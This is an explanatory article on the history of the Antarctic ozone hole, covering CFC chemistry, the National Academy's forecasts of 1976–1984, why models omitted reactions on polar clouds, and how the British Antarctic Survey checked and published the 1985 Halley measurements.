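# The Antarctic ozone hole and the Ozone Trends Panel: how a scientific assessment handled a finding no model had predicted, and what that shows for AI

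## The ozone layer, CFCs and what scientists expected before 1985

The Antarctic ozone hole is a region of severe ozone loss that forms over Antarctica each southern spring. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jon Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported it in May 1985, after October ozone above one of their stations had dropped by about 30%. No model had predicted such a loss. Between 1986 and 1988 an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, re-examined nearly all the world's ozone measurements to find out how much ozone was being lost. Its findings helped turn the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which planned a 50% cut in the industrial chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), into a full phase-out. The case is of some interest to people who assess artificial intelligence, because they also have to judge results that theory did not predict.

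The hole was a surprise because chemists already had a fairly definite idea of what CFCs would do. They expected the ozone layer to thin by several per cent worldwide over a century or so, mostly at a height of about 40 km. This prediction rested on sound chemistry, and part of it came true.

### What ozone does and how scientists measure it

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms, O₃. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 km above the ground, and about a tenth lies in the troposphere, the layer below. Douglass, Newman and Solomon (2014) explain in *The Antarctic ozone hole* that ozone absorbs solar ultraviolet light at wavelengths below 320 nanometres that no other gas in the atmosphere absorbs. This light damages DNA, and in people more exposure means more skin cancer and cataracts.

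Scientists usually measure the ozone layer by total column ozone, meaning all the ozone above a point on the ground. The unit is the Dobson unit (DU), named after George Dobson, a pioneer of ozone research. At sea-level pressure and 0°C, a column of 100 DU would form a layer 1 mm thick, and 300 DU a layer of 3 mm. Because a column figure adds up the ozone at every height, a gain at one altitude can cancel a loss at another.

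Sunlight makes ozone and also breaks it up. Solomon, in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (1999), starts her history of the subject with the scheme that Sydney Chapman published in 1930, which in simplified form has four reactions (M stands for any other molecule that carries off the spare energy):

- O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O
- O + O₂ + M → O₃ + M
- O₃ + light → O₂ + O
- O + O₃ → O₂ + O₂

The middle two reactions are very fast. When light splits an ozone molecule, the loose oxygen atom nearly always joins an O₂ molecule within seconds to form ozone again, so almost no ozone is lost. Only the last reaction removes ozone for good, and it is slow. Anything that speeds it up lowers the amount of ozone. Between 1950 and 1971, chemists worked out that hydrogen and nitrogen compounds do this as catalysts, without being used up. Paul Crutzen showed it for natural nitrogen oxides, and Harold Johnston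 showed it for the exhaust of the supersonic aircraft then being designed.

### Why CFCs reach the stratosphere intact

CFCs are compounds of carbon, fluorine and chlorine that industry used as refrigerants and as propellants in spray cans. The two most common were CFC-11 and CFC-12. James Lovelock and colleagues found in 1971 that almost all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 ever produced was still in the air. The gases persist because they barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and because they do not react with soil, the sea or anything in the lower atmosphere.

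Ultraviolet light of about 190 to 230 nanometres destroys CFCs, but the ozone layer shields them from it until they rise above most of the ozone, at about 24 km. This takes time because the air carrying them climbs at only about 0.4 mm a second (about 35 metres a day). Air enters the stratosphere mainly in the tropics, rises, then moves towards the poles and sinks. Most of it turns towards the poles before reaching 24 km.

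Solomon uses this circulation to estimate the lifetime of CFC-11. In about five years, air equal to a tenth of the lower atmosphere passes through the upper stratosphere and loses most of its CFC-11 there. Destroying most of the gas takes about ten of these five-year cycles, so its lifetime is around 50 years. Douglass and colleagues give a lifetime of 102 years for CFC-12. Even if all emissions stopped at once, the chlorine supply would take many decades to run down.

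### The chlorine cycle of 1974

Two papers of 1974 supplied the theory. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone showed that chlorine could destroy ozone catalytically, and Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as the main source of chlorine in the stratosphere. Put together, the steps for CFC-11 are these:

1. CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl
2. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
3. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

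The first step frees a chlorine atom. In the second, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide, ClO. In the third, ClO reacts with a free oxygen atom to form ordinary oxygen and releases the chlorine atom, which can then react with more ozone. The chlorine cancels out when steps 2 and 3 are added, leaving O + O₃ → 2 O₂. This is the same overall reaction as Chapman's slow loss reaction, but it happens faster with chlorine.

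A small amount of chlorine can destroy a much larger amount of ozone through such a cycle. *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion* (Cicerone, 1982) gives the example of a catalyst that repeats its cycle 10,000 times before something stops it. At one part per billion, that catalyst can control a gas present at ten parts per million. One of two side reactions usually stops chlorine. A chlorine atom can react with methane to form hydrogen chloride (HCl), or ClO can combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). Chemists call these products reservoirs because they hold chlorine in a form that doesn't destroy ozone. Before 1985 they believed that, at any given time, the reservoirs held most of the chlorine released in the stratosphere.

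All of these are gas-phase reactions, meaning they involve only gases. The scheme included no reactions on the surfaces of particles, which later proved decisive over Antarctica.

The predicted height of the damage follows from step 3, which needs free oxygen atoms. In the lower stratosphere the air is dense enough to turn almost every free oxygen atom back into ozone at once, so ClO seldom meets one. Higher up, the atoms last longer and more of the CFCs have broken down. Together, these effects make the predicted loss greatest near 40 km. Cicerone wrote that "no serious doubt at all exists on this point", and in 1999 Solomon reported that gas-phase chemistry had removed about 10% of the ozone at that height, as predicted.

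Scientists expected the ozone loss to be global because the atmosphere mixes CFCs so thoroughly. Most emissions came from the Northern Hemisphere, but winds spread the gases through the whole lower atmosphere in a couple of years, and the air then rises into the stratosphere through the tropics. The total amount of chlorine above the South Pole is therefore nearly the same as above the industrial regions. Ozone loss could still vary from place to place, since it depends on how much of the chlorine is out of its reservoirs. But nothing in the gas-phase scheme gave scientists reason to expect that the reservoirs would release their chlorine over one continent in one season.

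The loss would grow slowly because CFCs accumulate. They have lifetimes of 50 to 100 years, so with steady emissions the amount in the air keeps rising for generations, until CFCs break down as fast as they are emitted. Chemists called this balance the steady state, and most forecasts given to governments referred to it.

### The Academy's forecasts, 1976–1984

In the United States those forecasts came mainly from the National Academy of Sciences, a private body chartered by Congress, and its working arm, the National Research Council. Their reports were scientific assessments, organised expert judgements of what is known on a question, written for decision makers. The preface to the Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982) describes how that report came about. A 1977 law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to report to Congress on the ozone layer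 every two years, and in spring 1981 the agency asked the Council for help. A committee of five took on the chemistry and physics. It made no measurements of its own, but commissioned papers from six consultants, sent them to independent reviewers, and delayed its report until it could use the results of an international workshop held in May 1981. The aim was to tell policy makers "what we know now, what we do not know", and how soon the uncertainties might be resolved.

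The headline number in each report was the expected loss of ozone averaged over the globe. Secondary accounts disagree on some of the figures:

| Report | Expected global loss | CFC emissions assumed | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 2–20%, best estimate about 7% | constant at 1973 use | Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* |
| 1979 | 11–16% | not stated | Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges* |
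| 1982 | 5–9% | 1977 rate | Douglass and colleagues |
| 1984 | 2–4% | not stated | a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) |

The Academy expected ozone loss to proceed slowly, according to an account of its 1976 forecast in Resources, a policy magazine. The loss would begin at about 0.1% a year and reach 3.5% after 50 years, half of the final 7%. These numbers fit the curve loss = 7% × (1 − e^(−t/72)), with t in years, which is a reconstruction and not the Academy's own formula. Its time constant of 72 years falls between the lifetimes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, as it should if the build-up of those two gases determines how fast ozone is lost.

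Accounts differ most on this same report. Pielke, a policy scholar who has written on the ozone case throughout his career, says that in 1976 the Academy projected a loss of 15–18% over a century, about twice the best estimate in the magazine Resources. The magazine's account is probably more reliable, because it dates from the time and states the emissions on which the estimate was based. If the best estimate in 1976 was 7%, the forecasts rose before they fell, rather than falling steadily from 1976 to 1984 as Pielke's figures show.

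Cicerone's account fits the second version better. He charted the estimates of ozone loss made between 1974 and 1981, and wrote that he would not be surprised if they continued to "oscillate". All of them assumed constant CFC releases at the 1975 rate, so the changes came entirely from the chemistry. Laboratories kept remeasuring reaction rates, and modellers added compounds they had left out, such as chlorine nitrate. After 1979, for example, new rates for several reactions of the hydroxyl radical (OH) lowered the amount of OH that models calculated below 30 km. OH frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so less OH meant less active chlorine and a smaller loss of ozone. By 1981 the calculated steady-state loss had fallen to perhaps 6%.

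Sources also differ on what the 1982 figure means. Douglass and colleagues describe it as the loss after 100 years if CFC use "continued to grow at the 1977 rate", while NJIT calls it the eventual loss. An eventual loss exists only if emissions level off, which suggests that the estimate assumed emissions stayed at their 1977 level rather than growing at the 1977 rate. The National Academies' *Causes and Effects of Changes in Stratospheric Ozone* (1984) has the subtitle *Update 1983*, which is presumably why Pielke dates the same 2–4% figure to 1983.

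All the later forecasts fell within the Academy's 1976 range of 2–20%, so in that sense the Academy never had to retract anything. But a range that wide gave little help to anyone deciding how far to cut CFCs. It also covered only the global average and gave no information about any single region.

Cicerone saw several weaknesses in this work. The basic concept of the models had not changed since before anyone suspected CFCs of harming ozone. Most models treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column and reduced air movement to a rate of mixing between heights. Newer two-dimensional models, which added latitude, gave nearly the same global average. Hardly anyone had yet combined the chemistry with a proper model of the weather. Nobody had positively detected chlorine nitrate in the stratosphere, or four other compounds on which the calculations for the region below 30 km depended. He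 thought the total amount of ozone overhead might hardly change if extra ozone formed below 25 km while the upper layers lost theirs. He complained that research had concentrated on this total and paid too little attention to shifts of ozone between altitudes and latitudes. The Council printed his paper as an appendix and did not put it through its own review.

### Many reports and a treaty without controls

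Between 1976 and 1984 the National Research Council produced six reports on CFCs or the wider family of halocarbons. The preface to the 1982 report lists the first four, along with two other volumes on ozone and related topics. According to *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977), the first two came out on the same day, 13 September 1976, one on the chemistry and the other on health, climate and possible controls. Brasseur, an atmospheric scientist who compared the official literature, names NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the European Communities and the British government as other publishers. He found that their opinions "even sharply differed in certain cases", so a government that disliked one estimate could usually find another.

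International bodies had also begun to produce assessments. A committee of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) issued one in November 1979. The chronology in WMO (2014) starts with *The Stratosphere 1981* and continues with the three volumes of *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. WMO prepared this series with UNEP and national research agencies so that governments with different policies would share one scientific text.

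The United States banned CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, two years after the Academy's first reports and while the estimates were still changing. Pielke takes the ban as evidence that governments can act well before scientists agree, and the dates clearly support him. The forecasts then fell, which gave critics grounds to attack the ban. In March 1984 the *Christian Science Monitor*, which Pielke quotes, argued that the country had acted more from fear than from foresight, but conceded that supporters of a ban had urged it as a matter of prudence and had never claimed proof.

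Governments moved more slowly. In March 1977 experts met in Washington at UNEP's invitation to review the subject and agree on how to divide up the research (UNEP, 1979). Eight years later, on 22 March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It called for more research and the exchange of information, but contained no controls on CFCs because the negotiators had failed to agree on any. Farman and his colleagues published their Antarctic measurements two months later.

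## Why the models left out the decisive reactions

The forecasts left out heterogeneous reactions, in which gases react on or inside a particle or droplet. Over Antarctica, these reactions happen on the particles of polar stratospheric clouds, which form in the deep cold of winter. The reactions turn the chlorine reservoirs back into forms that destroy ozone. Chemists had discussed such reactions for ten years and had seen the most important one happen in their own apparatus. But they had reasons, most of them good, to think it would hardly happen in the stratosphere.

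### Surfaces as a way of losing chlorine

At first, researchers mostly asked whether surfaces might reduce the CFC problem. If dust or droplets destroyed CFCs in the lower atmosphere, less chlorine would reach the stratosphere. The National Research Council's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Halocarbons* (1979) has a 14-page chapter on "inactive sinks", processes that would remove CFCs from the air without harming ozone. Desert sand was one candidate. Laboratory experiments in 1977 indicated that near-ultraviolet light, which does not affect CFC gas alone, can break CFCs down in the presence of sand.

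Chemists correctly ruled out an unknown sink for CFCs in the lower atmosphere. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, describes the deciding test, which compared the amount of each CFC released with the amount still in the air. The resulting lifetimes matched those he and Molina had calculated twenty years earlier by assuming that nothing in the lower atmosphere removes the gases. An unknown sink, on sand or anywhere else, would have made the measured lifetimes shorter.

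Surfaces had therefore entered the debate as a possible reason to worry less about CFCs, and once they proved too weak to remove CFCs, scientists had less reason to think about them. The assessments also relied on one another. NASA's *Chlorofluoromethanes and the Stratosphere* (1977) started from the Academy's report of September 1976, which saved work but probably made it easier for a gap in one report to carry over into the next.

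Cadle, Crutzen and Ehhalt (1975), in *Heterogeneous chemical reactions in the stratosphere*, added four surface reactions to a one-dimensional model: the breakdown of ozone, the joining of oxygen atoms, the reaction of dinitrogen pentoxide (N₂O₅) with water inside sulphuric acid droplets, and the oxidation of sulphur dioxide. None of the four involved chlorine. They concluded that all except the joining of oxygen atoms might be important. The results depended on the fraction of collisions with a droplet that end in a reaction, and Cadle and colleagues asked for experiments to measure this fraction at stratospheric temperatures.

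Ten years later, chemists still lacked this number for the compounds that mattered. In *Stratospheric Chemistry*, a chapter of the international assessment *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, the assessors set out how they judged surface reactions. The rate at which a gas reacts on particles is

rate = γ × Z

where Z is how often a molecule hits a particle and γ (gamma) is the fraction of hits that lead to a reaction. The ordinary particles of the stratosphere are droplets of sulphuric acid, and a molecule there hits one roughly every 3 to 28 hours. Laboratories had usually measured γ at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Multiplied out, a molecule would wait somewhere between four months and 300 years before reacting on a droplet. A chlorine atom reacts with ozone far sooner than that, so the assessors rightly concluded that droplets remove hardly any active chlorine.

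The reservoirs were a harder case. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react with so little else that even a slow surface reaction could make a difference to them. The most important candidate was

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

This reaction empties both chlorine reservoirs at once, and sunlight easily splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms. The assessors calculated that the reaction would matter if γ reached about 1 in 2,000, well inside the range that laboratories had found for other gases. They used a one-dimensional model, which did not represent the poles or winter. Nobody had a value of γ for this reaction, and the assessors admitted that the data did not show which reactions speed up on surfaces. They still judged the effects of aerosols minor and "unlikely to change our overall picture of the chemistry of the stratosphere".

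### A reaction on the walls

The 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico had made the question more pressing by increasing the amount of aerosol in the stratosphere about tenfold. Sherwood Rowland and H. Sato studied the reactions of chlorine nitrate in the laboratory and presented their results at a meeting in Feldafing, West Germany, in 1984. A fuller paper on how chlorine nitrate reacts with water followed in 1986.

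In *Interview of Guy Brasseur* (Brysse, 2009), Brasseur, an ozone modeller, recalled Rowland asking at the Feldafing meeting whether the reservoirs were really stable or might react with each other and release their chlorine. Rowland had measured the reaction between chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride, found it very slow in the gas phase, and told the audience that he saw no danger in it. Brasseur was looking back 25 years, and Rowland may have been less reassuring than he remembered, since Rowland had also suggested before 1985 that the two compounds might react on surfaces.

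Chemists who worked with chlorine nitrate knew that it breaks down quickly on the walls of laboratory vessels, which makes it very hard to prepare. In *Heterogeneous Chemical Processes in Ozone Depletion*, Molina recalls that many atmospheric chemists were surprised to find it fairly stable in the stratosphere. For a chemist measuring the rate of a gas-phase reaction, a reaction on the wall is a nuisance that spoils the measurement, and much of the skill lies in separating the two.

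Chemists had known for some time that hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate react quickly in the laboratory. In 1985, Molina and his colleagues attributed the fast reaction to surfaces in the apparatus and found that the gas-phase reaction was very slow. That year's assessors called this the emerging consensus and noted that any effect on the stratosphere would have to come from the surface reaction.

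For *A kinetics study of the homogeneous and heterogeneous components of the HCl + ClONO₂ reaction*, Friedl et al. (1986) passed the two gases through a flow reactor at 298 K (25°C) and tracked them by their infrared absorption. The gas-phase rate constant was at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ cm³ per molecule per second, a tenth of the smallest value that the assessors thought would matter. Friedl's team used the rate on the reactor wall to estimate the rate on stratospheric particles. Because both gases would have to stick to the same particle, they concluded that the reaction would be negligible under most stratospheric conditions. They submitted the paper in August 1986, fifteen months after Farman's team had reported the ozone hole.

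Applying the reactor results to the stratosphere seemed sound at the time. Molina explains that chemists were thinking mainly of sulphuric acid droplets, which seemed to help the reaction only weakly. They also assumed that two gas molecules would have to meet on the surface at the same moment, which almost never happens. Ice seemed no more likely to help, because a study of 1893 had found that when hydrogen chloride solutions freeze, the acid stays out of the crystals unless it makes up more than about 24% of the mixture by weight. Other work near the freezing point supported this finding, and the stratosphere contains far too little hydrogen chloride to reach that concentration.

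From 1986 Molina's group checked these assumptions at lower temperatures. Ice that formed from dilute solutions held between a quarter and a third as much hydrogen chloride as the liquid around it. At about 200 K (−73°C), hydrogen chloride moved several millimetres through solid ice within minutes, almost as fast as it moves through water. At least one in five hydrogen chloride molecules that struck ice stayed there. Because the ice already holds hydrogen chloride, the reaction needs only a chlorine nitrate molecule to hit the particle, rather than a double collision. When the group put both compounds on ice, they measured Cl₂ coming off fast enough to explain the observations over Antarctica.

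These experiments also partly supported the older view of ordinary droplets. The reaction stopped on ice that held a lot of nitric acid, and Molina expected concentrated sulphuric acid to be just as poor a surface because it binds its water too tightly. Chemists had measured the wall reaction correctly but wrongly assumed that surfaces everywhere in the stratosphere would behave like the ones they had in mind.

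### Clouds and chemistry in different hands

Patrick McCormick and colleagues at NASA's Langley research centre had published satellite sightings of the clouds in 1982. The 1985 assessment mentioned "polar high altitude clouds" in one sentence, as a place where surface reactions might have some effect, but all its calculations were for sulphuric acid droplets. The chemists knew that the clouds existed, but they treated them as a side issue and did not ask how reactions would proceed on particles that cold.

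Brasseur told Brysse that modellers knew nothing at all about surface chemistry, and he doubted that models would have revealed the ozone hole without the observations. He could imagine a laboratory chemist warning them that vessel walls destroy these compounds. They might then have tried adding particles to a model, though not necessarily the polar clouds. He also recalled that the world had only about ten ozone modellers in the early years and that each assessment called on them. Several assessments could therefore agree without anyone outside the group having checked the list of reactions.

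By Brasseur's account, both parts of the explanation may have been presented at Feldafing in 1984. He remembered the American chemist Susan Solomon listening to Rowland's talk, and he thought McCormick's group had probably reported on the clouds there too. Solomon connected the reservoirs with the clouds only after Farman's paper appeared. Until then, nobody had a measured ozone loss that called for such a connection.

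### Narrower ranges around an incomplete model

*Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments* (O'Reilly, Brysse and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of doubt about a model. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values that go into the model, such as the rate of a known reaction. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model contains the right processes. The paper found that experts assessing ozone and the West Antarctic ice sheet described parameter uncertainty fairly well but had far more trouble with structural uncertainty, and sometimes avoided it entirely.

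By 1985 chemists could measure the rates of the important reactions between a radical (a highly reactive fragment such as Cl or OH) and a molecule to within about 10% at room temperature, according to *Stratospheric Chemistry*. Twenty years earlier they had known most such rates only to within a factor of ten. But they had sometimes been too confident. The accepted rates for two key reactions of OH, with nitric acid and with hydrogen chloride, had moved well outside the original error margin of 20%.

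The forecasts also seemed to become more precise. The Academy's range for the eventual ozone loss narrowed from 18 percentage points in 1976 to 2 in 1984, when the springtime loss over Antarctica was already well under way. The reports assumed different emissions, so the comparison is rough, but a reader could easily take the narrower range as a sign that scientists were closer to the truth.

A standard result in statistics shows how a range can shrink around a wrong model. If L is the forecast loss and M is the choice of model, then

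Var(L) = E[Var(L | M)] + Var(E[L | M])

The first term is the average spread within each model, which comes from its parameters. The second is the spread between the central forecasts of different models. An assessor who considers only one set of processes sets the second term to zero, however uncertain the processes are.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a gas-phase model forecasts an ozone loss of 3%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that a model with an extra process forecasts 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the second model has a 10% chance of being right, the combined standard deviation is 8.7 points. Halving the parameter errors in both models reduces it only to 8.3. Years of work on reaction rates would halve the gas-phase model's own error range while barely reducing the real uncertainty.

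The assessors of 1985 suspected that their models were incomplete. Calculated ozone above 40 km did not quite match the measurements, and nobody could explain the seasonal changes in the amount of nitrogen trioxide (NO₃). They wrote that "something is wrong with our description of the atmosphere". They had included every reaction known to be significant, but nobody had searched systematically for unknown ones. They proposed doing so with a grid of all atmospheric constituents. For each pair, chemists would ask whether a reaction at the highest plausible rate would change the composition of the air. This was a sensible idea, but it might not have caught the Antarctic reaction, which is between hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. That pair was already on their list, and the grid would also have needed to cover surfaces and temperatures.

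### When better measurements make a forecast worse

The fall in the forecasts shows a further problem, called negative learning, in which new information makes scientists' beliefs drift away from the answer that later proves right. This can happen even when the data are good. The new OH rates that lowered the forecasts after 1979 may well have been better than the old ones, but they corrected only the gas-phase part of the calculation, and the error from the missing surface reactions remained.

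Bayes' rule helps to explain why these measurements gave no warning. Evidence changes the odds between two models only if it is more probable under one than under the other, and a model that nobody has written down is not assigned any probability. The rate at which OH reacts with another gas is the same whether or not clouds release chlorine over Antarctica, so measuring it more accurately doesn't help determine whether they do. It does change the gas-phase model's forecast.

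In *Learning about ozone depletion*, Crutzen and Oppenheimer (2008) use the photochemistry of ozone to show how scientific learning can mislead policy makers. They see the greatest risk where researchers combine limited observations with simplified models of a complex system. Stratospheric chemistry before 1985 fits this description closely. Most models treated the atmosphere as a single column, and when Cicerone reviewed the field in 1982, nobody had positively detected chlorine nitrate in the stratosphere.

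Later measurements suggest that the forecasts moved the wrong way. Rowland reports that by 1995 the northern temperate zone had lost nearly 10% of its total ozone in winter and spring, and 5% in summer and autumn. The 1984 forecast was a loss of 2–4%. This comparison is not conclusive, because Rowland's figures are regional and the forecast was a global average. But Solomon explains in her review that surface reactions also matter under relatively warm conditions, so leaving them out affected the forecasts for regions well beyond Antarctica.

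A forecast sometimes falls because it is being corrected. Brasseur's example is the American research programme on supersonic aircraft in the early 1970s. Laboratories later found that some reactions were much faster than chemists had believed, and the expected damage to ozone shrank, which he regarded as a correction. But a misleading drop can also follow a better measurement, so scientists working at the time can't tell from the lower estimate alone whether it has moved toward the truth or away from it.

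### Whether the omission was reasonable

There is a fair reply to much of this criticism. Assessors have to report what the evidence supports, and before 1985 nobody had evidence that clouds release chlorine in the stratosphere. If modellers had been free to add imagined reactions, they could have produced almost any forecast. According to Brasseur, Solomon assumed in her first model of the ozone hole that clouds speed up the reaction between the reservoirs, without knowing how, and found that ozone could disappear within months. This was a valuable hypothesis because there was a real hole to explain, but a few years earlier it would have been one speculation among many.

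Most of the other speculations came to nothing. The 1985 assessors also considered sodium from meteors and ions made by cosmic rays. Under a 1976 proposal, a nitrate ion destroyed ozone in step with the solar cycle, but the bare ion turned out not to occur in the stratosphere, and its reaction with ozone was slow. An assessor who had included every such idea in the forecast would usually have been wrong.

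This reply is a convincing reason for leaving surface reactions out of the central forecast, but a less convincing defence of calling their effects minor. The assessors' threshold of 1 in 2,000 lay within the range of measured values, and they had no measurement for the reaction in question, although Cadle and colleagues had asked for such measurements ten years earlier. The experiments were difficult, however, and the assessors asked for more work on the reservoirs and described surface chemistry as "problematical".

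The way assessors organised their work may also have played a part. *Discerning Experts* (Oppenheimer et al., 2019) examines assessments of ozone, acid rain and sea level rise for sources of systematic error, including how experts deliberate and how managers run the process. The 1985 chapter covered surface reactions under "special issues", along with sodium and ions, and the test of their importance used a model of an average column of air. Nobody had the task of asking about the coldest part of the stratosphere under that arrangement.

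With the same evidence, the assessors could have stated the forecast more carefully, by saying that it held only if fewer than about one in 2,000 collisions with a particle led hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate to react, and that nobody had measured this on polar clouds. Governments would still have had no warning of an ozone hole, but they would have known which experiment could overturn the forecast. That experiment did not take long once Molina's group began its work on ice in 1986, and the group published the result in 1987.

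## The discovery of 1985 and the measurements that already existed

The measurements that contradicted the forecasts came from Halley, a British station on a floating ice shelf at 76° south. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jon Shanklin published them in *Nature* on 16 May 1985, according to the BAS Club's *Marking 40 years since the discovery of the ozone hole* (2025). A Japanese station had also recorded low ozone in 1982, and by the end of 1984 a team at NASA had satellite data showing the full extent of the hole. The British and American groups had both collected decisive readings well before anyone analysed them.

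### The Halley record

Halley has a continuous ozone record from 1956, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Its instrument, the Dobson spectrophotometer, compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one of them strongly and the other weakly, so the more ozone there is overhead, the dimmer the first becomes relative to the second. Leaving out the scattering of light by air, the relation is

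log(S/W) = log(S₀/W₀) − k × m × X

Here S and W are the intensities of the strongly and weakly absorbed light at the ground, S₀ and W₀ are the same intensities above the atmosphere, k is a known constant for the two wavelengths, and X is total column ozone. The factor m is the length of the light's slanting path through the ozone layer divided by the length of a vertical path, and grows as the sun gets lower.

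Observers at Halley could not measure S₀/W₀ directly, so on sunny days they took readings at different times, as m changed and the ozone stayed roughly the same. They then plotted log(S/W) against m, which is called a Langley plot. The points fell on a straight line, and its value at m = 0 was the reading above the atmosphere. In *Interview of Jon Shanklin* (Norton, 1999), Shanklin explained that the British relied on this method because sending an instrument away for comparison with the world standard would have interrupted the record for about two years.

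Working out one ozone value took about ten minutes with log tables and a slide rule, and the observers made up to a dozen measurements a day. When Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977, he found a large backlog that started in 1972 and so covered the years in which ozone began to fall. In an essay for the National Library of Scotland, *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*, he describes writing programs to calculate the ozone while supervising two colleagues who typed in the old sheets. Observers had sometimes noted the wrong time or swapped two digits, and he had to track down these mistakes one by one.

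The data the Survey had already analysed gave no cause for alarm. Farman's *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (1977) reported only small long-term trends at Halley and a second station, Argentine Islands. It followed a review that had found inconsistent calibration constants in the records from both stations.

Shanklin first noticed the fall while preparing for an open day at the Survey's headquarters. His accounts give different dates for this, from the late 1970s to 1983. He compared recent ozone values with those of a decade earlier, expecting no difference, so that he could reassure visitors about Concorde and spray cans. The recent October values were lower. Farman was not persuaded by a low October or two, because Antarctic ozone in spring depends heavily on whether the stratosphere warms early or late. In earlier work, he had identified the southern autumn as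 the best season for detecting a trend, because ozone varies least from day to day then. This was good statistical practice as long as the loss was about the same in every season.

Shanklin kept working back through the records until he could plot each spring's minimum. October ozone at Halley had averaged about 300 DU between 1957 and 1972, according to the British Antarctic Survey's *Ozone Bulletin 08/97* (1997), and normally rose to about 355 DU in November. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, 1986) describes a smooth, spring-only decline from about 1975. The October value first fell below 200 DU in 1983, as the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) notes in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* By 1984 the ozone layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades.

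Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on NASA's ozone data at the time, write in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that theory had led scientists to expect a global ozone loss of about 1% a decade. They add that nobody expected to see such a small change for a decade or longer, because natural variation and instrument drift would hide it. Shanklin recalls that his own group thought it would take 50 to 100 years. Ozone over Halley had fallen by about 30% in roughly ten years, thirty times the expected rate.

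This compares one place in one season with an average over the whole globe and year, so the loss at Halley did not by itself refute the global figure. UKRI gives the area of the hole as 20 million square kilometres, about 4% of the Earth's surface. A 30% loss over that area for two months lowers the global annual average by 0.30 × 0.04 × 2/12, or about 0.2%. An assessor who watched only the global average, the headline number in the Academy's reports, could have missed the hole.

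### Checks before publication

A faulty instrument was the obvious explanation for such a drop. In the summer of 1981–82, Shanklin had sailed to Halley with a new Dobson, number 123, and run it beside the old one, number 31, for two weeks. The Survey had planned to buy the new instrument anyway, but he told Norton that the low readings were a small part of the reason for the comparison. The hut had room for only one instrument, so the new one stood outside on the snow at about −12°C. Its makers had used fused quartz instead of natural quartz, and the temperature correction they supplied was wrong at that temperature. Once Shanklin had worked out a better correction, the two instruments agreed.

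Gardiner and Farman then had Shanklin check the data again. Monthly tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal drift. The station changed its observers every two years, and the low values did not depend on who was observing. Pointing the instrument slightly away from the sun shifted the result by only a few Dobson units. The team gave most weight to direct readings of the sun, and subtracted the reading at one pair of wavelengths from the reading at another so that errors common to both cancelled. Shanklin thought the calibration might be accurate only to about 10%, but the fall in ozone was three times as large.

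The timing of the loss was also good evidence against an instrument fault. The sun stands about as high over Halley at the beginning of March as in mid-October, so m is nearly the same. An error in S₀/W₀ would therefore shift the calculated ozone by about the same number of Dobson units in both seasons, but Shanklin saw no change in March. A fault would have had to appear each spring and vanish by autumn without affecting the lamp tests.

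He also looked up other Antarctic stations in the Red Books, in which a data centre in Canada published ozone measurements from around the world. Most showed plausible decreases, but none was as clear as Halley's. Some records were patchy, and at the South Pole the sun rises too late for observers to see most of the hole. Shanklin wrote a draft paper in early November 1984, and it went to *Nature* around Christmas. Shanklin recalled that Farman would have gone on checking for much longer and that Gardiner had to press him to publish.

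### The explanation in the paper

Farman also insisted that the paper needed a chemical explanation. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) opened *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* by criticizing the forecasts. Recent assessments had used one-dimensional models for 30° north. People often accepted the results "by default as global estimates", and the Antarctic measurements showed why this was a mistake.

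Their own explanation started with inorganic chlorine, which is released when CFCs break up and was increasing everywhere. They thought the Antarctic stratosphere was uniquely sensitive to the extra chlorine because it stays very cold from midwinter until several weeks after the spring equinox. Their explanation also relied on how the amount of ultraviolet light varies with height near the pole. They expected the chlorine to act mainly by changing the ratio of nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) to nitric oxide (NO). Chlorine monoxide turns NO into NO₂ by giving it an oxygen atom, so more chlorine shifts the balance towards NO₂.

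Farman's team was right about chlorine and that the cold mattered, but wrong about how the two were connected. They proposed gas-phase reactions, but later work traced the loss to reactions on polar stratospheric clouds. Douglass and colleagues explain that these clouds also remove nitric acid from the air, which leaves less reactive nitrogen in the gas. Less reactive nitrogen was therefore available for the nitrogen chemistry central to the 1985 explanation than the team assumed.

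The evidence for chlorine was also weaker than the paper's most famous graph suggested. The graph showed October ozone falling as CFCs rose, with the CFC scale upside down. Shanklin told Norton that the team had adjusted the axes to make the curves match, and that perhaps they shouldn't have. Almost anything that had risen steadily since the mid-1970s would have fitted equally well.

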